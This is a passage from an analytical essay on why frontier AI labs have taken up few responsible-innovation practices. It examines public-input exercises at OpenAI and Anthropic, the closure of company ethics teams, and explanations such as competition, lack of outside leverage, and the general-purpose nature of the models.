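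British funders have taken a lighter approach. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council summarises its policy on responsible innovation as AREA: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. These correspond closely to the four dimensions, and the council applies them to AI as to other fields. It expects researchers to think about them but doesn't prescribe how, so how they act is largely up to them. Public money has also funded two programmes on AI. Responsible AI UK, led from Southampton, funds research and builds networks, and BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), led from Edinburgh, brings in the arts and humanities.

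BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* draws seven lessons from earlier efforts in this area. Several repeat Brundage's complaints that narrowly technical approaches don't work, that good intentions aren't enough, and that the field has to involve the communities AI affects. Another is that people working on responsible AI must ask questions beyond ethics and legality, which leaves room to ask what AI is for. These lessons are the judgements of people inside the field and don't measure what the programmes changed.

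The same study quotes the British government's plan for AI, which calls for an industry that can "scale and be competitive globally". Researchers on these programmes can question that aim, but the government set it without waiting for their views.

### Foresight for governments

In principle, governments are better placed to act than a grant panel. In 2024 the OECD published a finished version of its framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies, which has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (which includes foresight), engagement with the public and other interested groups, agile regulation and international cooperation. A government that began with guiding values would have to say what it wanted a technology to achieve, but broad values, like von Schomberg's treaty goals, might not help it choose between projects.

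The framework is also advisory, so governments can adopt only the parts they like. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing the OECD, that governments still use foresight in technology policy only piecemeal.

Ojanen and colleagues tried one such method, a policy Delphi, on European AI policy. In a standard Delphi study, organisers question experts in several rounds, usually sharing the answers with them until they move towards agreement. In a policy Delphi, organisers look for disagreements instead. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

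The experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were. One was that the EU would set up new ways for people to take part in governing AI, such as citizen panels. The experts generally thought more participation was desirable but less likely. They also agreed that whether European AI law lasts will depend more on how well authorities enforce it than on its technical details.

Most forecasting exercises don't ask what is desirable, only what is probable. Asking both lets participants consider purposes. But the researchers asked experts, not citizens, whether citizens should have a say. Each round also included five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, whose institutions could help set up the citizen panels. If officials expect the panels to fail, they may not propose them, and the forecast will then look accurate.

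A proposal from the nuclear industry goes further than the OECD or the Delphi study towards asking why anyone wants AI in the first place. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, report that engineers already use AI to design reactor cores and plan maintenance, and that researchers are working on reactors that could run with few or no human operators. The two authors propose a global observatory to track these uses. It would need five things:

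- hindsight, or knowledge of how people governed similar technologies
- insight into the assumptions of those doing the governing
- "topsight", a view of how AI interacts with other technologies and their rules
- prescience, meaning attention to faint early signs of change
- engagement with the hopes and fears of different publics

They then use a version of Muiderman's categories to ask what the observatory should be for. It could reduce risks, help people create alternative futures together, or question the visions already driving the industry. They want all three but especially the last two, because they think the present course is purely technocratic and almost certainly reflects a vision of nuclear plants in which people are not part of the safety system. They would ask "where, how, and why" the industry uses AI.

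Asking why an AI system is wanted is easier in a single industry than for a general-purpose model. A utility that wants to replace control-room staff has a specific aim that its workers and neighbours can dispute. Verma and Williams also consider ordinary safety, since decisions about AI made now could contribute to an accident decades later, as the early choice of a sea wall's height did at Fukushima.

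As of 2025 the observatory was still a proposal. Its first job would be to record how the nuclear industry uses AI, since nobody has a full account. Verma and Williams would require people to declare their use of AI in every part of their work. They also warn that nuclear regulators have sometimes been too close to the companies they supervised. The observatory would need to be independent of the industry, and it would need a regulator willing to act on its findings.

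## What have AI companies done with them?

AI companies have used the methods of responsible innovation more than its name. Meta and Google each had a team called Responsible Innovation, and each later broke it up. Over the same few years, OpenAI and Anthropic asked many thousands of people about AI under other labels, such as "democratic inputs" and "collective alignment". These efforts are better judged by what people outside the company were able to change than by the number of teams or surveys.

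### What employees said in 2022

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) gives the best picture of where companies started. The researchers worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed 12 people about public participation in AI. Nine worked at companies developing AI, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside experts.

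The interviewees liked the idea of participation. One thought that a company building such a technology was obliged to involve people from various backgrounds, and another thought that listening to people would lead to better products and higher profits. But most of them could say little about what their own company did, and tended to list methods they had heard of. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally subject experts rather than members of the public.

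They also described several obstacles. Participation costs a lot, and often nobody in the company is clearly responsible for it. Employees worried about exploiting the people they consulted, and saw little reason to publish what they learned. General-purpose systems were hard to discuss usefully because they had no specific use to focus on. One employee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies probably made little use of these methods, and that the piecemeal projects they did run gave participants no decision-making power.

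The researchers sent 47 personal invitations and got only twelve interviews. Many of the people who agreed were already interested in participation, which would normally make companies look keener on it than they were. The interviews could also have missed some work, because employees may have kept quiet about confidential projects or not known what other teams at a large company were doing. A few examples were public, including DeepMind's work with the Royal Society of Arts on a citizens' jury about decisions made by algorithms, and Meta's citizens' assemblies on climate misinformation. The interviews took place before and after the launch of ChatGPT, so they can serve as a baseline for what followed but not as a description of the labs now.

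Groves and colleagues used Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation to sort the methods that came up. The ladder runs from officials manipulating people at the bottom to citizens controlling the decision at the top. The researchers put surveys and requests for comment near the bottom, workshops and consultations in the middle, and citizens' juries towards the top. That is generous to juries, since a company can ignore what a jury recommends. But the ladder is useful for judging the later attempts, most of which were some kind of survey.

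### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave several groups of outside researchers access. Some studied how credible the model's text seemed to readers, and others studied whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

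This had some features of a stage-gate, because OpenAI paused between releases, gathered evidence and then decided whether to continue. But it had no independent panel, and OpenAI made the decisions itself, with outside researchers supplying evidence. OpenAI also didn't fully control the timing, because two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

The main effect was to delay the full model by nine months. Some critics thought that the danger was exaggerated and that the delay hurt honest researchers most. Supporters thought it gave people time to prepare, for example by building tools to detect machine-written text. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the delay worked or because there was little danger in the first place.

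OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 suggests that labs sometimes borrow from these frameworks. The company anticipated several kinds of misuse and slowed the release because of them, which somewhat hurt its reputation among researchers. However, OpenAI had already trained the model when the discussion began, so people mostly argued about when to publish it.

### The teams at Meta, Microsoft and Google

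Unlike a single delayed release, a permanent team can ask questions about every product. Three large companies set up such teams, but none of them still exists.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported. The team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff, who worked with product teams and consulted academics and users about possible harms. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In late 2023, Meta also broke up a separate Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

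Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to real products. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes internal rules and reviews sensitive uses, and in 2024 it reported that more than 400 people across the company worked on responsible AI. Microsoft still had many people to write and apply rules, but it had lost the group whose job was to raise awkward questions while designers were still making choices, which is roughly what a visitor does in midstream modulation.

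Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed new products against the company's AI principles. In early 2024, Wired reported that Google had split up the team and moved most of it into trust and safety, which handles abuse of Google's products. The reviews could continue there, but people who work on preventing abuse are probably more likely to ask how someone could misuse a product than whether Google should make it.

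These closures are weaker evidence than they first appear. Many of the staff kept doing related work, and a team's name doesn't show that it had adopted the framework of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten. All three teams mostly reviewed products that others had decided to build, so even when fully staffed they didn't come close to letting outsiders question a product's purpose.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons. The protesters had persuaded a company to give up a use of AI, which hardly any formal exercise in this field has done, but they did it through public embarrassment and the threat of resignations rather than a procedure that others could reuse. Google removed the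 list of excluded uses from its principles in February 2025.

Meta has continued to consult the public on particular questions. In 2023 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. This was more serious than a survey because the participants studied the issue and talked to each other, though they could only advise Meta.

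### OpenAI asks for rules

OpenAI began by paying other people to design the consultation. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The $1 million total was generous for academic research, though small for a company that was raising billions. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants.

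The grants covered only how a model behaves. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI recognised that democratic oversight could also benefit other matters, such as the economic impact of AI and the guidelines for using it. Starting with a smaller question is a sensible way to test a new method, as long as somebody eventually addresses the larger ones. The winning teams produced tools and lessons about consultation, but OpenAI had not promised to follow their participants' decisions.

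The next step was to connect public opinion to a document that affects the product, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) described pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) gave a much fuller account of a second exercise.

For this one, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and explained each ranking. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, and the replies might range from a blunt correction to a neutral summary of what believers think.

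OpenAI then compared these rankings with its own rules by giving an AI model the Model Spec and having it rank the same replies as the rules would require. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, rather than because the Model Spec matched their views. OpenAI also chose the prompts and wrote or generated all the replies. Participants who thought a chatbot shouldn't discuss some topic at all could say so in their comments, but they could rank only the replies they were given.

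Next, researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals alongside the company's safety policy, its product plans and risks that participants had not considered, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of people. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't checked with the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

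There is a good argument for keeping this review. A person comparing two replies can't see what happens when a chatbot gives the same kind of reply to millions of people, and participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another. But the review also limited the public's influence, most of all over the more fundamental rules. OpenAI said that the higher a rule stood in its hierarchy of instructions, the less likely input was to change it.

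Still, OpenAI changed its rules partly because of what outsiders told it, and released the data so that others could check its work. In a later description of the Model Spec, OpenAI said it was continuing to invest in collective alignment as one way to help keep people in control of how AI behaves.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic gave the public more influence, though mostly over an experimental model. It trains its models using a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023, it had a grading model compare two possible replies and pick the one that better fitted a principle such as "choose the response that is more honest". It then trained the main model to give more replies of that kind. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

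The Collective Intelligence Project is a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, it argued that steering a model with written principles makes democratic oversight easier than other training methods do, because members of the public can help write the principles without understanding the code.

Anthropic published the first results in October 2023, in a post called *Collective Constitutional AI*. A 2024 conference paper with the same title, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment more fully. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The invitation read, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements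 and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers took out duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Polis then sorted the voters into groups with similar opinions, and found two. To choose the winners, the researchers multiplied together the share of each group likely to agree with a statement:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

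If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the researchers would have left this statement out, even though more than three-quarters of all voters support it if the groups are the same size. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and gets in. The formula keeps the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also drops whatever the two groups disagree about. For instance, a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights failed, as did one that favoured individual liberty over collective welfare.

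Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers selected public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they also had 95 ideas. They chose this cut-off to make the two documents similar enough for a fair comparison.

They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and disability had one of the largest improvements. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later thought was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

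The experiment was only partly inclusive. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had been confused in earlier trials. They also removed statements about things a constitution couldn't change. One of these, a proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record, was about who should have the technology, but participants never got to vote on it. They did have some room to challenge the product's purpose. They voted on "AI should not give advice", which would have ruled out much of what chatbots are for, and it failed because few people agreed.

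### What reached the product

Anthropic used the public's constitution only for the research model and kept its own version for its commercial models. In *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the models it released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the public process to its own version, telling Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. It said the principle reduced stereotypes in the models' answers.

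According to Anthropic, its own constitution already contained about half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution. It adopted one of the several dozen remaining ideas. Millions of people still went on to use a model whose rules had changed slightly because of what a thousand Americans said. None of the practitioners whom Groves and colleagues quoted in 2022 could point to a similar change.

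In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the constitution with a much longer document that explains the reasons for Claude's values. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) praises the new document's seriousness but objects that it neither mentions the public experiment nor incorporates its lessons. According to Abiri, Anthropic's researchers showed that democratic input works, and "the company's product arm ignored the evidence."

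That last claim is too strong, because the product side did use one principle in 2024. Abiri also treats a 50% overlap as a 50% divergence, which may mislead, because if only one document mentions accessibility, the writers may not disagree about it. Neither correction changes Abiri's main point, that publishing a document makes a company's decisions transparent but gives nobody else the authority to make them.

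The 2026 constitution did have outside help. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers and list several Claude models among the contributors. ITPro reports in *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* that the experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. This matches Groves and colleagues' finding that companies turn to specialists more readily than to the public.

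Abiri also describes a dispute that did concern AI's purpose. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but argues that legislatures and the public should settle such questions, rather than relying on one chief executive's courage. Neither the 1,002 Americans nor anyone like them had a role in this dispute, although it concerned AI's purpose much more directly than anything they had voted on.

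### Asking people what they want from AI

Anthropic has since asked the public more open-ended questions about the purposes of AI. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. Anthropic reported that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, and described the role they wanted AI to play in their lives. People can more easily raise things the company hadn't thought of in an open conversation than when ranking four replies. But everyone who took part had already chosen to use Claude, so the interviews largely missed people who avoid AI or wish it didn't exist.

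In the first round of the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic surveyed 52,000 Americans about their biggest hopes and concerns about AI. Anthropic reported that only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Respondents were eager for the benefits but feared disruption, and they wanted the companies to be accountable. Their answers differed little by party, region or education.

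Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 15% figure. The figure is also awkward for the whole approach, because a company that surveys people and then decides what to do about their answers is still making the decisions that few of them trust it to make.

Only part of what the company does with the answers is public. On its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic says that the team that does this kind of research uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, design new tests and improve products. The team is a form of what Guston called integration, because it does social research inside the organisation that builds the technology. The interviews also appear in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. Its foreword quotes a worker in Colombia who got to cook with their mother because AI had finished some tasks for them.

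The *Public Benefit Report* is the fullest account any of these companies has given of what it is trying to achieve. It measures Anthropic against five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, strengthening democracy and making sure that everyone shares in the benefits. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust comments at the end. However, Anthropic says the document explains how the company itself defines success. A survey can show whether people like those aims, but Anthropic doesn't have to change them in response.

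### How thin is the uptake?

AI companies have a more substantial record of seeking public input than they did in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought it several times, and each has changed a rule for a commercial model as a result. They have also been fairly open about what went wrong, which the employees interviewed by Groves and colleagues would not have expected. More than 900 times as many people talked to Anthropic's interviewer as took part in the National Citizens' Technology Forum, though the forum's members spent far longer on the subject.

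The claim that AI companies have adopted little of these approaches holds up better when it is about how much power they gave participants. Participants had the most power in Collective Constitutional AI, where their votes largely determined the principles for a working model, but Anthropic never sold that model. In all the other formal exercises, participants gave advice or information and the company then decided what to do with it. None of the companies promised in advance to accept the result, or to explain publicly each time they didn't.

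The public exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic that led to identifiable changes were about how a chatbot should answer. Google's decision to rule out weapons and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon were about what AI should be used for, but those decisions came from protest or from management. No lab has yet asked outsiders whether it should train its next model and agreed to act on the answer, although the 2026 proposals to slow AI development have made that question less hypothetical.

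Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have more reason to publicise consultation than its absence. They may also have run useful exercises that they never published. The table sorts the known attempts by their main question and by how much power they gave people outside management.

| Attempt | Main question | Power of those taking part | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
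| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | Product: how might people misuse it? | Outside researchers supplied evidence | OpenAI published the full model nine months later |
| Teams at Meta, Microsoft and Google, closed or split up 2022–24 | Mostly product: what harm could it do? | Staff advised, and sometimes consulted outsiders | Some product decisions, with little public record |
| Google employees' protest, 2018 | Purpose: should Google help with this at all? | No formal power, but strong pressure | Google ruled out weapons, then dropped the list in 2025 |
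| Meta's forum with Stanford, 2023 | Product: how should chatbots behave? | Participants deliberated and advised | No commitment to adopt the advice |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Process: how could the public help set rules? | Teams designed and tested methods | New tools and lessons for OpenAI |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Product: what principles should a chatbot follow? | Votes largely set the rules for a research model | One principle went into Claude 3 |
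| OpenAI's input on the Model Spec, 2025 | Product: which reply is better? | Participants ranked replies, and staff decided | OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes |
| Anthropic's interviews and survey, 2025–26 | Partly purpose: what do people want from AI? | Participants described hopes and fears | Anthropic says such research informs its products |

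## Why have frontier labs taken up so little?

At least six explanations are possible. Competition may stop labs from sharing information and control, and outsiders may have no way to make them share. A model with almost unlimited uses may be too hard for the public to judge. A company founded to build general AI may be unable to ask whether to build it. Safety staff may come from fields with different habits, or the frameworks may be of little use to a company.

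There is good evidence that deadlines and commercial targets push this sort of work aside, and fairly good evidence that outside pressure makes companies take it more seriously. The evidence is mixed on whether general-purpose models are too hard to judge and whether the frameworks are at fault. Explanations based on a company's founding purpose and professional culture are plausible, but researchers have hardly tested them.

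Any explanation also has to account for why the labs did take up risk management. Several wrote frontier safety frameworks before the law required it, even though safety tests cost money and can delay a release. An obstacle that affects both approaches equally can't explain why labs adopted risk management and mostly left the alternatives.

### Secrets and control

The argument about competition comes mainly from Blok and Lemmens (2015). In *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, they object that von Schomberg's idea of a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other is naive. A company often makes money because it knows something others don't, such as how to solve a problem or where a product will sell for more than it costs, and it loses that advantage if it tells everyone. It may also want outsiders to know less, since investors and governments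 may support it without being able to check its claims.

Sharing control is just as hard. Investors lose their money if a project fails, so Blok and Lemmens think investors alone will still decide whether to fund it. Campaign groups may not want to share responsibility either. A group that helps to develop a product can get some of the blame if the product turns out badly, and people may accuse the group of working with the enemy.

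If a lab asked a citizens' assembly whether to train its next model, the members would want to know what the model was likely to do, when it would be ready and what it would cost. The lab's competitors would want the same information. If the assembly said no, shareholders could lose billions, and the members would bear none of that loss.

Blok and Lemmens argue mostly from theory, and they noted that few researchers had studied responsible innovation inside companies. A little evidence from AI companies supports their argument. One employee interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that publishing the details of a participation project could give away intellectual property.

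But secrecy is probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI released the data from its consultation on the Model Spec, and an assembly could discuss whether a lab should automate AI research without seeing any code. In *Challenging the ideal of transparency as a process*, Blok, Lubberink and colleagues repeat that an innovative company survives by knowing more than others, though they also mention the intuition that some transparency is necessary. Labs have shared information more readily than decisions, which fits the explanation about investors better than the one about secrecy. If a lab handed over a commercially important decision and could still raise money, that would count against both explanations.

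### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

Competition also affects what staff have time to do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on the lead researcher's interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The team contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so secrecy also makes this subject hard to study.

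The interviewees rarely met open hostility, and most engineers and managers liked the idea of ethical AI. But product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. One interviewee imagined a typical reply: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Reviews went much better at the design stage, but product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when big changes were expensive.

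Companies also judged their staff on measures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to produce comparable numbers. A former intern had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving harmful material alone than by slowing its spread, but he never saw evidence that strong. Another interviewee recommended tools for testing fairness, but there was often no clear answer when engineers asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?"

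Ethics staff usually had no authority to stop a launch and relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupted. One intern had three bosses in three months. Teams that depend on goodwill are also easy to close, as happened at Meta, Microsoft and Google.

Some staff coped by changing how they described their work. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. This approach probably helps get a bug fixed, but it is a poor way to argue that the product shouldn't exist. Several interviewees, though, remembered cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all.

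Speaking up could also be risky. One man left his company partly because he expected he would have to become a whistleblower if a problem came up near a launch, and he saw nothing that would protect him. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, found the same pattern in 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The review also found progress since 2023, as many companies have made fairness testing and documentation routine, and some count documentation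 towards employees' performance targets.

Most of these studies rely on interviews with people in the industry, many of whom work on responsible AI and may think their work deserves more support. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. "Responsible AI" in this literature mostly means fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, rather than responsible innovation as Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten defined it. But companies that struggle to find time for a fairness test will probably find even less time to discuss whether the product is worth making.

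These problems may come from competition or just from being a large organisation. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups, which have to fight to survive, find it harder to support this work than large technology companies do. That suggests competition matters, although start-ups also have less money. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for ethical oversight that exists on paper but has little effect on a company's decisions. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents. All four face intense competition, so the comparison can't show how a company under less pressure would behave.

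Academics are a better comparison because most have no product to launch. Responsible innovation made little headway in Horizon 2020 either, which competition for customers can't explain. Academics tended to do this work when someone with power over their paper or grant asked for it.

### Nobody outside can insist

A research council could stop the SPICE balloon from launching, and Stanford could withhold a grant until a team had finished its ethics review. Frontier labs, however, get most of their money from investors and customers, who generally want a return or a useful product.

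The state deals with these companies mostly as a regulator, a role that von Schomberg (2019), in *Why Responsible Innovation*, contrasts with its role as a funder. When a government funds research, it picks technologies to encourage, usually to make the country more innovative and competitive, but as a regulator it lets the market determine the benefits. So when private investors fund a technology, the public loses its most natural chance to ask what the money is for.

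Advocates of responsible innovation didn't always want legal power to enforce it. Valdivia and Guston (2016), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, called it "not a doctrine of regulation" and promised that it would give researchers and businesses more options. That was a sensible way to win over people who feared a ban, but it gave nobody the means to make a reluctant company take part.

The example of privacy suggests that regulation can influence what AI practitioners prioritize. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank ethical concerns. Privacy came first in all four, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. The reviewers attributed privacy's high rank to privacy law. Practitioners in Europe were also more aware of responsible AI, and often said they had learned about it through the EU's data protection rules. Ali and colleagues' interviewees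 agreed that regulation would get leaders' attention, especially if it came with fines. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested copying the American rules for medical devices, which they said require companies to involve patients.

But legal or financial pressure can also produce paperwork without changing practice. In finance, recruitment and health care, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already apply, Deng and colleagues found companies that formally required fairness tests but assigned no one who knew how to run them. The European Commission had plenty of power over its grant applicants but largely left responsible research and innovation out of its criteria for choosing projects.

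The labs' safety frameworks also fit this explanation poorly, because the labs wrote the first ones without being forced to. Some of their leaders feared catastrophe, and the labs may have hoped to influence later laws. Leverage is most useful for getting a company to do things it has no reason of its own to do, and letting outsiders challenge its purpose is probably one of them. A government could test the explanation by making this a condition of something labs want, such as a large contract. If the labs then held a few meetings and changed nothing, the lack of leverage would look much less important.

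### A technology without a fixed use

A nurse can say a lot about whether a hospital should let software decide which patients a doctor sees first, but it is harder to know what to ask her about a model that sorts patients, writes advertisements and debugs programs.

Some employees had noticed this by 2022. One told Groves and colleagues that "being in a product team can be really focusing", because participants gave clearer feedback when the conversation had definite goals. Another recalled inviting members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't think it had been useful.

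*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) makes a broader argument about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other people build products. It describes a tension between how widely a model can be applied and how much power a local community has to shape it. To get round this, it suggests adding two layers on top of the foundation where people can take part: a "subfloor" that supports many related uses, and a "surface" for each particular use. In banking, for example, customers might help set common rules for all AI systems that deal with loans, and then comment on one bank's chatbot. The paper's cases, in health care, banking and journalism, are all hypothetical.

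This plan would give people something concrete to discuss, though the lab would still decide whether to build the foundation.

Generality is probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic got usable opinions from the public about how a general-purpose chatbot should behave. If generality were the main obstacle, companies with more specific products should have little trouble consulting users at the start. But Deng and colleagues found that these companies usually involve users late, after settling a product's main features, and mostly to find faults.

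Risk managers couldn't list every use of a model either, so they tested what it could do. A lab could likewise ask the public about capabilities, for example whether it should build a model that could replace the lab's own researchers. People would need some background first, but they wouldn't need to know every product that might follow.

### Is the framework any use to a product team?

A product manager who is asked to be more reflexive six weeks before launch may not know what to do that week. The four dimensions of responsible innovation come with examples and techniques, but no criteria for deciding when she has done enough.

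Deng and colleagues found more than 100 studies in which researchers described existing tools and guidelines for responsible AI as too abstract for real projects. In one of these, a survey of over 1,000 senior executives in Europe and the United States, organisations had trouble using large technology companies' published guidelines because the guidelines didn't match the stages of development. Most of the tools in this literature are more concrete than responsible innovation, so engineers who find a fairness guideline vague are unlikely to know how to apply a concept like "reflexivity".

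Blok and Lemmens raise a more basic problem, which is that writers on responsible innovation say nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology but still ask people to take responsibility for them. Blok and Lemmens give the example of biofuels, which many groups helped to develop and which looked promising to most of them. Farmers then grew more crops for fuel, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most. A manager could reasonably ask what the consultation had achieved. Advocates would answer that anticipation isn't prediction, but that argument is unlikely to persuade someone who has to justify the cost.

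Better tools do seem to spread. Few of the practitioners in these studies knew the software kits for testing fairness before 2022, but many have used them in their daily work since 2023. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) gives a reason not to expect too much from better tools. The researchers set out to improve a technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found a more pressing problem, which was that many staff felt these didn't apply to them and resisted using them. The study covered one organisation and included only a handful of formal interviews, so it may not be typical.

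A version of the framework that fits easily into a product team's schedule might also leave out the question of why the team is making the product. The practices that spread through companies were mostly ones that people could measure or document, which are also the easiest to fit into risk management. The European Commission did something similar when it turned responsible research and innovation into six keys.

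Someone could test whether vagueness explains the low uptake by offering a lab a ready-made procedure, such as a stage-gate with a purpose criterion and an outside panel. If the lab still refused, its reason would be something other than vagueness.

### A purpose settled in advance

Brundage has summarised OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The mission is about who should benefit from AGI, and it presupposes that somebody will build it. People join the company because they believe in this goal, and investors fund it, so an employee who asks whether AGI is a good idea is more or less asking whether the company should exist.

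The main evidence for this explanation is that no lab has let outsiders decide whether it should train its next model. That is suggestive, but every other explanation here predicts it too. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, cited by Ali and colleagues, found that many AI ethics statements treat building AI as inevitable. According to Blok and Lemmens, even writers on responsible innovation tend to assume that innovation is good and means new technology, so AI companies aren't unusual in this respect.

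A fixed mission to build AGI doesn't easily explain what happened at Meta and Microsoft. Neither company began with that mission, and either could drop an AI product and carry on, but their responsible innovation and ethics teams didn't last. Even a lab that is certain it should build AGI could let the public decide smaller questions, such as whether the lab should work for the military or automate its own research first.

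Anthropic has at least publicly raised the larger question by admitting that speeding up AI might be good or bad for the world. It is hard to tell whether a lab that decided it was bad could act on that conclusion, because there is very little public evidence about what happens inside a lab when somebody proposes not to build a model.

### Where safety researchers come from

Many people who work on AI safety learned about it outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The community built the field through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by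 creating their own intellectual world, its members avoided some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Responsible innovation developed mostly among academics and research funders, so a safety researcher could have a long career without coming across it.

Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities. It also found several research problems that the two fields share.

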